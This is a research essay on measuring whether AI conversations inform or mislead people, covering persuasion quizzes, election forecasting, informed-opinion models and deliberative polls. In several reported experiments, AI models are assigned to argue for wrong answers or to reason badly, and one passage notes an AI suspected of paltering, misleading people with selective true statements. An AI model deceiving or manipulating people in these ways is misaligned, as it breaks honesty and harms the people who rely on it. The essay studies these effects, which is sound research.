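Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured the accuracy of people's answers directly. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was paid for talking them into an assigned answer. A random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that the advice might or might not be helpful.

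| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

The human persuaders and Claude both changed many answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so the last column alone makes it look as if the humans had no effect and Claude hardly any. An average accuracy score is informative only if researchers also know whether the AI was arguing for right or wrong answers.

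Claude's false arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, and its true ones raised it by 12.2. But accuracy had less room to rise than to fall, because people got only about 30% of answers wrong on their own. Claude's true arguments eliminated about two-fifths of those errors, while its false arguments overturned only about a fifth of the answers people would have got right, so the truth had some advantage. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions had similar results. People got 75.3% of answers right alone, 83.6% after true arguments and 57.8% after false ones.

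The quiz recorded answers immediately, so we can't tell whether these people kept believing what Claude had told them. Some became warier during the quiz. Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. People who had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its later advice.

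### Assistants that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues studied this wariness in four experiments. Participants answered the 30 puzzles, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers compared how often the AI changed people's answers in the fifth conversation, depending on how often it had been right in the first four.

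| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | AI had always been right | AI had been right half the time | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students), conversations only | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (420 students), conversations only | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People trusted a bad assistant less when they saw the correct answers. Without those answers, the AI's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Trust also seemed to start high and fall with evidence of errors, whereas the researchers had expected that an AI would have to earn it.

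The third experiment comes closest to isolating redirection. In its last round, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Of those who had a conversation with the AI, 42% abandoned their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer. The researchers estimated that fewer than 3% would have switched by chance. Because they ethically had to tell everyone the correct answers at the end, the experiment can't show how long the errors would have lasted.

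Liu and colleagues' participants grew warier of Claude even though nobody is reported to have marked their answers as they went, probably because they knew many of the answers and could spot Claude's mistakes. Jones and colleagues made such mistakes harder to spot by choosing early questions on which each participant was confidently right about half and confidently wrong about the other half (in the third experiment, three right and two wrong across all five). Participants' certainty therefore did little to help them judge who was wrong when they disagreed with the AI. People who ask a chatbot about a medical symptom or an unfamiliar law are probably in a similar position, and they may never get prompt feedback on the answer.

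The truth had an advantage only in some conditions. In the third experiment's first four conversations, among people who got no feedback, the AI succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48% when arguing for a false one. With one-line messages the figures were 25% and 32%, so people seem to have needed to hear the arguments to tell the difference. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence on the last question, and true answers had no advantage on it. Conversation may help people discern the truth much more when they already know something about the subject.

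A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and participants saw the correct answer each time. Participants agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the humans in 65%. In the last conversation, GPT-5 changed 90% of answers if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. A good record hardly helped the humans. It is sensible to trust an AI more when it has been right, but this means that an AI that has earned people's trust on easy questions can mislead them more effectively on a hard one.

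### What a good score can miss

An accuracy score can miss paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Costello and colleagues suspected their AI of paltering when it promoted conspiracy theories despite instructions to be accurate. Suppose a council is considering a new bypass, and an AI accurately explains three benefits without mentioning three equally important drawbacks. A quiz on the benefits will show that people learned, but their overall judgment of the bypass may have moved away from what a full account would support. Researchers can guard against this by writing the quiz before the conversations and including the facts that each side would rather leave out.

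People may also reach the right answer for a bad reason. In one of Jones and colleagues' transcripts, a human adviser persuades the participant of the correct answer with mistaken reasoning. The accuracy score improves as much as it would if the participant had understood the problem. A follow-up puzzle that depends on the same principle would show whether they had.

Overconfidence is easier to detect if researchers look beyond the share of correct answers. On the last question of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy fell slightly after the conversation, from 51% to 47%, while average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. On this scale, 0% confidence means a coin toss, so those confidence levels correspond to probabilities of about 60% and 88%. If everyone had held the average confidence, the Brier score would have worsened from about 0.26 to 0.42.

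Making an AI's explanations more persuasive does not seem to help people judge its advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of AI predictions. Among those who saw persuasive explanations, 18 of 80 people in one group and 19 of 80 in another were more accurate than the AI. The share was larger among people who saw a neutral explanation or none. This result was exploratory, but it fits the idea that persuasive explanations discourage people from using what they know.

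Questions of value have no answer key. An AI could persuade someone to support a higher minimum wage by getting them to care more about low-paid workers, without changing their score on any factual question. Political opinions depend on values as well as facts, so even a perfect fact quiz in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* would probably have missed part of what changed.

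### Questions nobody can answer yet

Forecasting questions avoid some of these problems. If researchers ask in November what an exchange rate will be at the end of December, neither the participants nor the AI can look up the answer. The researchers don't know the answers either, so they can't choose questions to suit a conclusion.

Forecasts also make it easier to tell acceleration from redirection, because people who never talk with an AI usually learn the outcome eventually too. After an election, nearly everyone who follows the news knows who won. If AI users in September give the eventual winner a probability that the comparison group doesn't reach until October, they are about a month ahead. They could be ahead on one election by luck, so researchers would need many questions.

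Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, including the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea that December. One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the methods of the best human forecasters. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The comparison group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. Compared with that group, average error was 24% lower for people using the first assistant and 28% lower for people using the overconfident one. Without a Bitcoin question on which answers were unusually far off, the reductions were 41% and 29%.

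An assistant designed to reason badly still improved people's forecasts. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471%, while the good assistant was only 20% too high. Perhaps people had so little idea of these quantities that almost any figure helped, or perhaps they ignored its worst advice. Either way, scoring better than the comparison group does not mean that the AI guided people well, because a different source might have helped them more.

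Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied how people used the AI in a small pilot where 77 adults forecast real events listed on Polymarket, an online prediction market. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

| Who made the forecasts | Number of people | Average score (lower is better) |
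|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone | – | 5.5 |

People who asked the AI to check a guess did worse than people with no AI. Ming suggests that the conversation reinforced their guess when it should have challenged it, which would be misdirection even though the AI never argued for a side. But the two smallest groups had only nine people each, and Ming sorted participants by their behavior, so the groups may have differed from the start. A larger experiment could test the idea by randomly assigning people to form a guess before or after consulting the AI.

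Forecasts can't cover every political question. People can predict next year's unemployment rate, and researchers can later check their predictions against the actual rate. But if people predict what the rate would be under a tax that parliament then rejects, there will be no result to score them against.

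## Can better-informed people show where others would end up?

Votes and policy views can't be checked against a set of correct answers. Political scientists faced this problem long before chatbots existed, when they wanted to know how people would vote, or which policies they would support, if they knew more.

### Why polls swing when results are predictable

In 1988 Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate for US president, was at one point 17 points ahead in the polls, and he lost by 8. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, asked how campaign events could move the polls so far when political scientists could predict the result months in advance. Gelman and King, in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, compared forecasts that used economic and political data with polls from about the same time.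 These are the errors in the Democratic share of the vote, in percentage points:

| Election | Forecast | Average poll |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 1988 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1992 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Their explanation is that people eventually vote according to their *enlightened preferences*, the choices they would make with full information and time to consider it. These choices depend on what Gelman and King call fundamental variables, such as a voter's party, ideology and economic situation. Most people have little reason to study the candidates in June, so they answer pollsters based on whatever they have picked up. Dukakis, for example, looked more conservative than he was because he had just run against Jesse Jackson in the primaries. Voters learned more about him during the campaign, and by November most could make the choice their circumstances already implied.

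Gelman and King tested rival explanations on 49 polls from 1988, covering 67,492 people. Question wording greatly changed how many people said they were undecided, but hardly changed the split between the candidates. Republicans weren't becoming less willing to state a preference when their candidate was doing badly, since the undecided share rose and fell together in both parties. Demographic groups among Democrats and independents grew more distinct as election day approached, and race and ideology predicted people's choices better at the end than at the start. We would expect both changes if voters were learning which candidate suited them.

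From 1964 to 1992, support for the Republican candidate rose after every Republican convention and fell after all but one Democratic convention. Voters could have predicted these swings, so they were not updating as Bayesians would. Most of a convention's effect had faded by November. The slower movement towards the forecast is more like the path voters would take unaided, and better information in July could have sped it up.

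However, Gelman and King had no direct measure of what voters knew, and they write of their explanation, "We cannot prove this conclusion". The explanation also depends on two campaigns with roughly equal resources, each able to correct the impressions the other creates. Gelman and King would expect the forecasts to fail if one side were much stronger. A popular chatbot that favored one candidate could create such an imbalance if no equally popular chatbot favored the other.

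### Did campaigns change what voters cared about?

Race and ideology might also have become better predictors because the campaigns persuaded people to give them more weight. That would be redirection, and the 1988 polls alone can't rule it out. Bafumi, Gelman and Park (2004), in *What Does “Do Campaigns Matter?” Mean?*, proposed using the previous election as a guide. They estimated how age, race, income, party and other characteristics had predicted votes in 1996, then used those weights to give each person surveyed in 2000 a score, *Z*. At each stage of the 2000 campaign they fitted

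log-odds of voting Republican = *a*₀ + *a*₁*Z*.

If *a*₁ is 1, the old weights apply at full strength, and if it is 0 they predict nothing. The weights come from an earlier contest with different candidates, so a rise in *a*₁ can't simply reflect new weights that people learned from the current campaign.

Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, extended this to three elections and about 86,000 people.

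| Campaign | *a*₁ in spring | *a*₁ just before the election |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 2004 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 2008 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Voters did move back towards the old pattern each time, but the practical change was modest. The model's advantage over a guess that ignored voters' characteristics grew by 2 to 5 percentage points. The surveys questioned different people at each stage, so they can't show that any individual reached their own endpoint. And if both parties press the same themes every four years, earlier persuasion may have produced the old pattern.

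An AI experiment could use the same method. Suppose voters talked with an AI in spring 2008 and their *a*₁ rose immediately to 0.95 and stayed there, while the comparison group stayed at 0.70 until the autumn and reached 0.95 in November. The conversation would have brought the AI group to the usual voting pattern about six months early, which would be good evidence of group-level acceleration relative to ordinary life.

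### How to estimate informed opinion

Most policy questions never come to a public vote, so people have no deadline for making up their minds. An *informed-opinion estimate* uses the best-informed people from each background to predict what others like them would think if they knew as much.

Researchers start with a survey that asks people for their opinions and their background, and measures how much they know about politics. They put knowledge, *K*, on a scale from 0 to 1 and fit a model such as

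opinion = *a* + *bX* + *cK* + *dXK*,

where *X* is a background characteristic. In practice there are many of these, including age, income, race and party. The last term, the *interaction*, allows knowledge to have a different effect on different groups. Finally, researchers set *K* to 1 for everyone and leave their backgrounds unchanged, which gives

informed estimate = *a* + *c* + (*b* + *d*)*X*.

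For a choice between two candidates, they model the probability of each vote instead, but the steps are the same.

Consider an invented survey on ending a farm subsidy. *X* is 1 for farmers and 0 for city residents, and support on a 0–100 scale follows

support = 45 + 5*X* + 25*K* − 45*XK*.

For city residents this reduces to 45 + 25*K*, so their support rises with knowledge, perhaps because they learn what the subsidy costs them. For farmers it reduces to 50 − 20*K*, so their support falls as they learn what they would lose.

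| | Average knowledge | Support now | Informed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 0.4 | 55 | 70 |
| Farmers | 0.5 | 40 | 30 |

If the groups are the same size, average support is 47.5 now and 50 at full knowledge. The average changes little because information would raise support by 15 points among city residents and lower it by 10 among farmers. A model without the interaction would also hide these opposing shifts, because it would have to move both groups in the same direction.

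### How far is actual opinion from informed opinion?

*Uninformed votes* (Bartels, 1996) applied the method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each voter seemed. Bartels found that shortcuts such as party labels did not fully make up for voters' lack of information, and that voters' mistakes did not fully cancel out across millions of votes. Many political scientists had hoped that one or the other would happen. An individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. Much of this cancelled out nationally, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost 2 points better. *How smart is the American voter?*, also by Bartels, puts actual choices about halfway between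 fully informed ones and coin tosses.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters reach their enlightened preferences by election day. One way to explain why forecasts are still accurate is that badly informed voters may make the same mistakes in every election. If ignorance usually helps incumbents, a model fitted to past elections will include that advantage and still predict well. Forecasts therefore show where voters normally end up, which may differ from where they would end up if they knew more. An AI that moved someone towards the forecast position could be moving them away from the one they would hold if better informed.

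Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, studied policy opinions in the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. Because some groups know much more about politics than others, ordinary polls can misrepresent what an informed public would want. The public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it was estimated to be if informed. A chatbot that moved every opinion to the left, or every opinion to the right, would therefore not reproduce the pattern Althaus found.

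*Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) points out that general knowledge is a poor measure of whether someone knows the facts relevant to a particular policy. A person may name every cabinet minister and still believe that foreign aid takes up a large share of the budget. Gilens found that policy-specific facts changed people's judgments in ways that general knowledge scores did not capture, with the largest changes among people with the highest general knowledge. So even people at *K* = 1 may be some distance from a fully informed view.

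A small gap between actual and informed opinion isn't always good news, either. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?* uses American surveys from 2004 to 2016 to examine whether facts have lost their influence. If they had, the gap should have shrunk over time, because better-informed people would no longer think differently from anyone else. But the gap would also shrink if everybody became well informed.

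### A test for AI conversations

These estimates suggest a test for AI experiments that the average treatment effect can't provide. If an AI is speeding up learning, it should move each group towards that group's own informed estimate. If it is pushing a line, it should tend to move every group towards the same position. In the subsidy example, two AIs might have these effects:

| | Support now | Informed estimate | After an AI that pushes everyone | After an AI that informs |
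|---|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 55 | 70 | 62 | 62.5 |
| Farmers | 40 | 30 | 47 | 35 |
| Average | 47.5 | 50 | 54.5 | 48.75 |

City residents end up with almost the same estimate whichever AI they talk to, so an experiment on them alone could not distinguish the two AIs. The difference shows up among farmers. Averages across the two groups are misleading because the AI that moved both groups halfway to their informed estimates appears in them to have had almost no effect.

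With more groups, researchers could summarise the pattern in a regression. Let *D* be the distance from a group's current opinion to its informed estimate, positive if the estimate is higher, and let *M* be the AI's treatment effect on that group. Then fit

*M* = *u* + *vD*.

The constant *u* is the push that every group receives whatever its estimate, and *v* is the share of the distance that the AI covers. For the AI that pushes everyone, *u* is 7 and *v* is 0. For the one that informs, *u* is 0 and *v* is 0.5. Most real conversations would probably have both effects.

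The baseline opinions used to calculate *D* should come from a separate survey. Otherwise, regression to the mean could make *v* look positive even if the AI taught nobody anything. Measuring *M* against a comparison group removes only part of this error if the groups started out uneven.

The test would be especially informative in an experiment with one AI arguing for the policy and another arguing against it. *u* should have opposite signs for the two AIs. If *v* were clearly positive for both, people would be picking out the information relevant to them even from a one-sided argument. If *v* were near zero for both, they would mostly be following the AI.

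No published AI experiment seems to have run this test. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had enough participants to compare many groups, but no measure of what people knew. Researchers would need to add a knowledge quiz before the conversation, or take the informed estimates from another survey that asked the same policy questions.

### The informed may simply be different

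The test depends on the accuracy of the estimates, which assume that a person who learned more would come to think like well-informed people from the same background. This is a strong assumption because people choose whether to follow politics. Those who do may be more curious or more partisan, or have friends who argue about politics, and surveys rarely measure all of these differences. Sometimes the opinion comes first, as when a committed opponent of the subsidy reads everything about it. Knowledge would then be correlated with an opinion without having caused it.

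In the example, support among city residents rises by 25 points between no knowledge and full knowledge. Suppose knowledge causes only 10 of those points, and the other 15 arise because people who dislike subsidies tend to read about them. Raising average knowledge from 0.4 to 1 would then add 6 points of support, not 15, and the true informed endpoint would be 61. The AI moved city residents from 55 to 62.5, which seemed to be halfway to their endpoint but would actually be slightly past it.

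Being well informed may also mean knowing one's party's positions. A Democrat who follows politics closely has heard the Democratic position many times, along with the arguments for it. If the best-informed Democrats and Republicans disagree more than the rest, each group may have worked out what serves its interests, or each may have learned its party's line. The model gives the same estimate either way, so an AI that only told people their party's position could score well on *v*.

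Some combinations of background and knowledge are also rare. If hardly any poor young people in the survey know a lot about politics, the estimate of what poor young people would think if they were better informed is mostly extrapolated from other people.

### What remains with stronger evidence

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing well-informed people only with less-informed people who resemble them as closely as possible in other ways. Levendusky (2011) re-examined the role of political information and found that its general effects were "much smaller than previous estimates suggest" (quoted in the blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought*, 2011). Levendusky leaves open the possibility that other kinds of information matter more to voters. If the usual estimates are too large, becoming well informed would change people's views less than those estimates imply,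 and an AI that moves opinion a long way is more likely to have moved it further than being well informed would.

Assigning information at random avoids the problem that people who choose to be informed may differ from those who don't. In part of his study, Gilens told some randomly chosen participants that crime had been falling, or that foreign aid took less than one cent of every federal dollar spent, before asking their views on spending. The facts changed their answers, so the effect of specific information isn't due only to the kind of person who knows it.

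*Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) addressed the worry about party lines with two experiments that varied what people knew about a policy and what they heard about the parties' positions. When people had a reasonable amount of information about the policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did. Most people rarely have such information, but they can evidently use it when they do.

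These experiments support part of the older claim, namely that ignorance keeps some people from views they would otherwise hold. But a general knowledge score is a crude guide to whose views would change and by how much. For an AI experiment, it would be safer to estimate each group's informed endpoint by giving a random part of the group balanced information on the policy in question, then measuring their opinions again. The values of *D* would then come from the effect of information on people like the participants, rather than from a comparison with people who had sought it out themselves. Deliberative polls do something similar on a larger scale, with discussion added.

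## Does a deliberative poll show what people would think on reflection?

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of citizens, gives them balanced information about an issue and a few days to discuss it, then surveys them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to learn what people would think if they had the time and information to consider an issue properly, whereas ordinary polls record what they think now. He told Salon (2025) that it had served its purpose well in 160 cases around the world. If deliberative polls can show what people would think on reflection, they give researchers an endpoint for questions with no verifiable answer, such as how many refugees to admit. Unlike an informed-opinion estimate, that endpoint would come from people who had heard the arguments.

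### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how a deliberative poll usually works. The organisers survey a random sample before showing participants any material. An advisory committee, whose members disagree about the topic, checks a briefing document that gives arguments for and against each proposal. Participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, in randomly assigned small groups. A trained moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without hinting at a personal view. The groups also agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another.

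Before going home, participants answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire. They never vote or try to reach a consensus, as a jury would, so nobody has to side with the majority in public. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without seeing the briefing or joining the discussions.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define a person's *full-consideration attitude* as the view they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe this attitude, and Luskin and colleagues argue only that good deliberation moves people closer to it. The two questionnaires can't confirm this because they show that a view changed, but not whether it moved toward or away from the full-consideration attitude. The evidence has to be indirect, such as whether the changes come from the discussion and whether different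 groups reach similar conclusions.

### America in One Room

The best-known American deliberative poll is *America in One Room*, for which 526 registered voters met in Dallas in September 2019. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at home.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of a 0–10 scale, and most of the others who took a position leaned the same way as the rest of their party. These were some of the largest changes:

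| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

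The control group's answers hardly changed, so the news that month can't explain these shifts. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Averaged across the published figures for all 26, the distance between the typical Democrat and the typical Republican fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. But it grew from 4.6 points to 5.0 on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure.

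The parties had the most room to converge on these proposals. Of the other 21, they moved significantly closer on only five. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed a different set of American deliberative poll questions and calculated that partisan distance fell by an average of 0.31 points.

Regression to the mean could also have produced some of the convergence, since anyone who starts at 0 or 10 can move only inward. Participants who started at these extremes moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. But they moved significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes, so regression to the mean probably doesn't explain most of the change.

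Participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' feelings about Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' feelings about Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Neither party's feelings changed in the control group.

### What remained a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

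| | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |

The three largest shifts had mostly disappeared because participants had moved back towards their old views. The overall effect relative to the control group also seemed to have disappeared. So the weekend's effect on policy views was mostly temporary.

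Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not undermine the method's purpose, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Participants had gone home to their usual friends and media in the middle of a bitter presidential campaign. The reply is a fair defence of using deliberative polls to advise governments, but in making it Fishkin and colleagues concede that the view people reach in Dallas is not the one they would settle on in ordinary life.

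The voting results seem to show a much larger lasting effect, but the two groups already differed before the weekend. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. Participants had to travel to Dallas for a long weekend, while the control group only had to answer surveys. At the start, the participants were better educated and less often white, and their policy score was 0.33 points more liberal, a larger difference than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved their overall score.

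They also included about 3 percentage points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans. If nearly everyone voted for their own party, this would account for about 8 of the 24 extra points in Biden's lead. Fishkin and colleagues point out that the differences between the groups stayed about the same from survey to survey, so people dropping out later did not cause the gap. But this doesn't rule out that the groups differed from the beginning.

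Their better evidence comes from a statistical model, which they built from the control group to predict people's 2020 votes from their characteristics and 2019 opinions, including their feelings about Biden and Trump. The model's predictions were about right for most participants, but those who had started slightly left of centre supported Biden more often than it predicted. In a further analysis, they attributed about 2 percentage points of Biden's support to the changes in policy opinions over the weekend, or about 5 points in that group. The weekend may well have affected some votes, but probably by much less than the raw figures suggest.

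Fishkin and colleagues think the event caused a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing. At the end of the weekend, they were no better than the control group at saying which party controlled each house of Congress, but ten months later they were better, so some had apparently kept learning by themselves. An intervention can therefore change what people pay attention to while barely changing their policy ratings, and a study of AI conversations that measured only those ratings would miss this.

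### Is it the briefing, the discussion or the anticipation?

Someone who accepts an invitation to a deliberative poll may read the briefing, follow the news more closely and argue with their family before the event begins. In a March 2002 poll near New Haven, Connecticut, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated the effect of the event from the effects of these earlier activities (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). The 133 participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share some of the property tax from new businesses. Everyone received material on both issues beforehand. The organisers randomly assigned half the groups to discuss the airport first and the other half tax sharing first, and surveyed everyone between the two sessions.

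At that point the two halves differed only in which issue they had discussed. These are their changes of opinion on tax sharing, on a scale from −1 (each town should keep its own revenue) to 1 (towns should share some without the state forcing them):

| | Discussed tax sharing first | Discussed the airport first |
|---|---|---|
| First interview to the survey between sessions | +0.31 | −0.01 |
| Survey between sessions to the end | +0.09 | +0.32 |

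Each half of the participants changed their views on an issue mainly when they discussed it. People who had received the briefing on tax sharing but had not yet discussed it had hardly changed their views, so neither reading the briefing nor anticipating the discussion can explain much of the change.

The results for the airport were different. Support for expansion fell by 0.17 on a similar scale among people who had just discussed it and by 0.09 among people who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group changed its views much afterwards. Farrar and colleagues suggest that most people had already made up their minds, since the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* notes that other deliberative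 polls have also found larger changes on less familiar issues. The explanation seems plausible, but with only two issues in one region, other differences between the issues could also account for the result.

Participants' average score on eight factual questions about the region and the two issues also rose, from 37% to 59%. On tax sharing, knowledge rose by 40 percentage points among those who had just discussed it and by only 6 among those who had not. Learning and changes of opinion therefore went together, although this doesn't prove that the facts changed anyone's mind.

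Each session included both a small-group discussion and questions to experts, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered more. Fishkin and colleagues cite the New Haven results and a later experiment by Sandefur and colleagues as evidence that information alone changes few opinions, but that claim is too strong as a general rule. Gilens changed people's views on crime and foreign aid spending by giving them a single fact, and balanced information durably raised Republicans' confidence in elections.

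Personal contact may also matter. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers of *America in One Room*, told Stanford University (2021) that "people began to see one another as human beings". Attitudes shifted as participants learned how a proposal would affect others in the room. The sample consisted of registered voters, so it included no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about their undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Opinion then moved sharply in favour of immigrants.

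Whether that counts as reflection is debatable. How a law would affect a real family is relevant information, and few people would want to decide without it. But the stories a group hears depend on who happens to be in it, and a group that included someone who blamed immigration for a lost job might have changed its views less.

### Would another sample reach the same view?

If a deliberative poll shows what the public would think, repeating it with different people should give roughly the same answer. Chance alone would cause some variation. People in the same group also hear the same arguments and influence one another, so 500 participants provide less information than 500 people answering separately. The *standard error* of the final average, a measure of how much it would typically vary from sample to sample, is approximately

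SE = (*s* / √*n*) × √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings, *n* the number of participants and *m* the size of each group. The last term, *ρ*, is the share of the variation in final opinions that lies between groups. If everyone in a group ended up agreeing but the groups disagreed with one another, *ρ* would be 1.

With 523 participants in groups of 13, and a standard deviation of 3 in their ratings on a 0–10 scale, the standard error is 0.13 if groups have no influence on their members (*ρ* = 0). If a tenth of the variation lies between groups, the standard error rises to 0.19, as if only about 240 people had taken part. Shifts of two points would still be far too large to attribute to chance, but shifts of a few tenths might not appear in a second sample.

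This calculation covers only differences between people and groups. Everyone at an event also gets the same briefing and hears the same experts, and the organisers would have to vary these to find out how much they matter. Luskin and colleagues' data include three polls from 1996 in which people in the service areas of three American power companies discussed future electricity needs. Comparing the three polls' conclusions would be a useful test, but the analysis pools them with 18 other polls to study group behaviour.

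Two polls allow a rough comparison on climate policy. In 2019, the environment was one of five subjects at *America in One Room*, and participants' overall position moved only 0.13 points towards climate action. Support for requiring zero-emission cars, trucks and buses fell among Democrats. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes a September 2021 poll in which a new sample of 962 people deliberated about climate and energy alone. Opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats grew more supportive of new nuclear power plants, while most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050.

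The two samples moved in the same overall direction, which is mildly reassuring, but the second moved much more decisively. Its members had far longer to discuss climate policy and answered different questions, so the polls don't show whether an exact repeat would give the same result. They suggest that the result depends on how much time people have to discuss an issue.

The 2021 poll also replaced human moderators with an AI-assisted online platform. The platform ran 104 video groups of about ten people, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil. It prompted the members to make important decisions themselves, such as whether the group had covered both sides of a proposal. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators.

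Automated moderation could help researchers test reliability because every group gets the same moderator. If groups still disagree, differences between moderators can't be the reason. But any bias in the platform would affect every group in the same way, so close agreement between groups could be misleading. A better test would randomly assign some groups to the platform and others to human moderators.

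A year later, before the 2022 midterm elections, the researchers looked for effects on voting. Participants who considered climate more important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while the control group showed almost no such connection. The weekend did not change the connection between support for Democrats and concern about crime, which participants had not discussed. This pattern fits the idea that deliberation helped people connect their votes with an issue. However, the researchers measured the importance of climate after the event, and the event may have changed who considered it important, so people who gave the same answer in the two groups may not have been comparable.

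### Do groups go to extremes or follow their most privileged members?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups towards a more extreme version of the view they started with. If most members lean one way, they hear more arguments on that side. Members also compare themselves with the others and shift to fit in. Other critics worry that men and richer or better-educated people dominate discussion and draw everyone else towards their opinions.

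Fishkin and colleagues respond that deliberative polls should weaken both of Sunstein's mechanisms. The briefing and the experts supply arguments that a lopsided group might not think of, and the confidential questionnaires reduce the pressure to conform. Luskin and colleagues tested this by measuring how each small group's opinions changed on each issue it discussed in 21 polls across several countries, which gave 2,601 cases. If the critics were right, all the percentages below would be well above 50.

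| What happened to the group's opinions | Share of cases | Average change (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| They became more alike | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Their average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| It moved towards the men's starting average | 46.4% | 0.008 |
| It moved towards better-educated members' starting average | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| It moved towards richer members' starting average | 48.5% | 0.000 |

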